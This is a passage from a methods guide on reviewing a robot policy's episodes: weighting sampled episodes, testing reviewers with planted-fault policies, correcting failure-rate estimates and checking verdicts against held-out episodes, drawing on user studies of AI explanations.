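Each label should give the selection rule and the example's weight. A flagged episode might carry the label "one of 50 drawn from 200 flagged; stands for 4", and an unflagged one "one of 100 drawn from 9,800; stands for 98". An example from an open-ended search has no weight, and its label should make that clear. People often ignore a selection rule even when they understand it, so the person preparing the set should also calculate the failure rate and print it next to the examples. To check whether the labels worked, the company can ask reviewers how often the robot fails. Answers near 14% mean that they pooled the episodes without weighting them.

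Reviewers should give their verdicts and reasons before they talk to each other. Otherwise the company can't tell whether three people reached the same conclusion independently or two of them followed the first. They should also judge each episode before seeing the score from a monitor or judge model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people assisted by an AI did best when they had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. A company that skipped this precaution could look at the episodes where the score was wrong. If the reviewers made most of the same mistakes, they were probably deferring to the score.

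### Testing the reviewers

A company can test its reviewers on policies with known faults. For example, it could train one robot to treat stairs as open floor and another to ignore wet surfaces, then prepare a review set for each with the usual selection rule. When reviewers approve a faulty robot, the company should check whether the fault appeared in the set. The reviewers missed the fault if it was there; otherwise, the selection rule needs to change, because better reviewers would not have helped.

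The test also needs sound policies, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted fault. Suppose reviewers reject eight of ten faulty policies and two of ten sound ones. If one in ten real candidates is faulty, then out of 100 candidates they will reject 8 faulty policies and 18 sound ones, so fewer than a third of their rejections will be correct. Ten faulty policies are also too few to measure the detection rate precisely, since if reviewers catch eight, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

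The same kind of test on single episodes can improve the estimated failure rate. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the robot's reviewers recognize 90% of bad episodes and mistake 1% of good ones for bad, the measured 1.78% becomes (1.78 − 1)/(90 − 1), or about 0.9%. The correction assumes that reviewers make mistakes at the same rates on flagged and unflagged episodes. If they don't, the company should correct each group's rate separately.

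An easier test can be misleading about which examples or explanations help. Buçinca and colleagues studied a simulated AI that explained its judgments about the fat content of meals by either showing four similar meals or listing the ingredients it had recognized. In the first experiment, which used the easier test, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They did equally well with both explanations, but 62% preferred the similar meals. In the second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. Among the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredients and 65% trusted them more.

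Yet when the AI was wrong, people still got the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredients. A company that had asked the second group which explanation they trusted would have chosen the one that protected them less from the AI's mistakes. How researchers observe people can also affect which explanation they prefer. When 11 people did the second task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, perhaps because talking made them examine the explanations more closely. A test should therefore have reviewers make the same verdict, under the same conditions, as they will in real work.

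In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could recognize what a policy was trained to do. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man policies with different rewards, one of which encouraged losing a life as fast as possible. For each question, 100 people saw a moment of play with one of four kinds of explanation and chose which of the four goals the policy was trained for.

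| Explanation | Right goal chosen (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards the player expected | 34.9% |
| Description of the player's next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced the action | 22.5% |

The life-losing player resembles a policy with a planted fault, and people often failed to recognize it. Even with the videos, only 45 of 100 answers about it were right, and in 21, people said it was trying to survive. People were generally overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When they were given descriptions of the next action, more confident answers were less accurate.

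Reviewers who will supervise a robot can be tested on how well they predict its behavior in new cases. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking them which change to a situation would make the policy act differently. For example, a reviewer might see the robot stop at a wet patch and be asked whether it would also stop if the patch were dry and shiny. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take, but warn that this measure is very noisy.

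### Checking verdicts on held-out episodes

Before the review starts, the company should set aside some random episodes that nobody uses to choose examples or train reviewers. After the review, it can compare the reviewers' verdicts with these episodes. If the reviewers expect 14% of episodes to be bad, but only two of 100 set-aside episodes are, their estimate is clearly too high. A sample of 100 could not distinguish 1.8% from 1%, so a company that needs to know the difference has to set aside far more episodes.

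Claims about particular situations should be tested on held-out episodes from those situations. If reviewers conclude that the robot fails only on wet floors, the company should check new runs on both wet and dry floors. It should also score failures separately, because they are too rare to affect the overall score much. If the company changes the robot or the selection rule in response, it needs new held-out episodes for the next check. Without these checks, the company may learn of its reviewers' mistakes only from accidents after deployment.

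The selection rule, the likely error and the most useful check all depend on the verdict:

| Verdict | Selection rule | Typical error | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to deploy | Critical states and searched-for failures, with random episodes for context | Approving a policy whose worst fault never appeared, or rejecting a good one over a freak failure | Planted faults and sound policies, prepared with the same rule |
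| Which policy is better | Cases where the policies act differently, with random cases run on both | Letting one large but rare difference decide | Fresh random cases run on both policies |
| When to step in | Failure patterns, with similar cases that the policy handles | Applying a pattern too widely or missing its early signs | Predictions on new cases near the edge of the pattern, counting missed and needless interventions |
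| How often the policy fails | Random episodes from every group, weighted by group size | Pooling the groups, or counting a reviewer's false alarm as a rare failure | A second reviewer for the most heavily weighted hits, and a fresh random sample |
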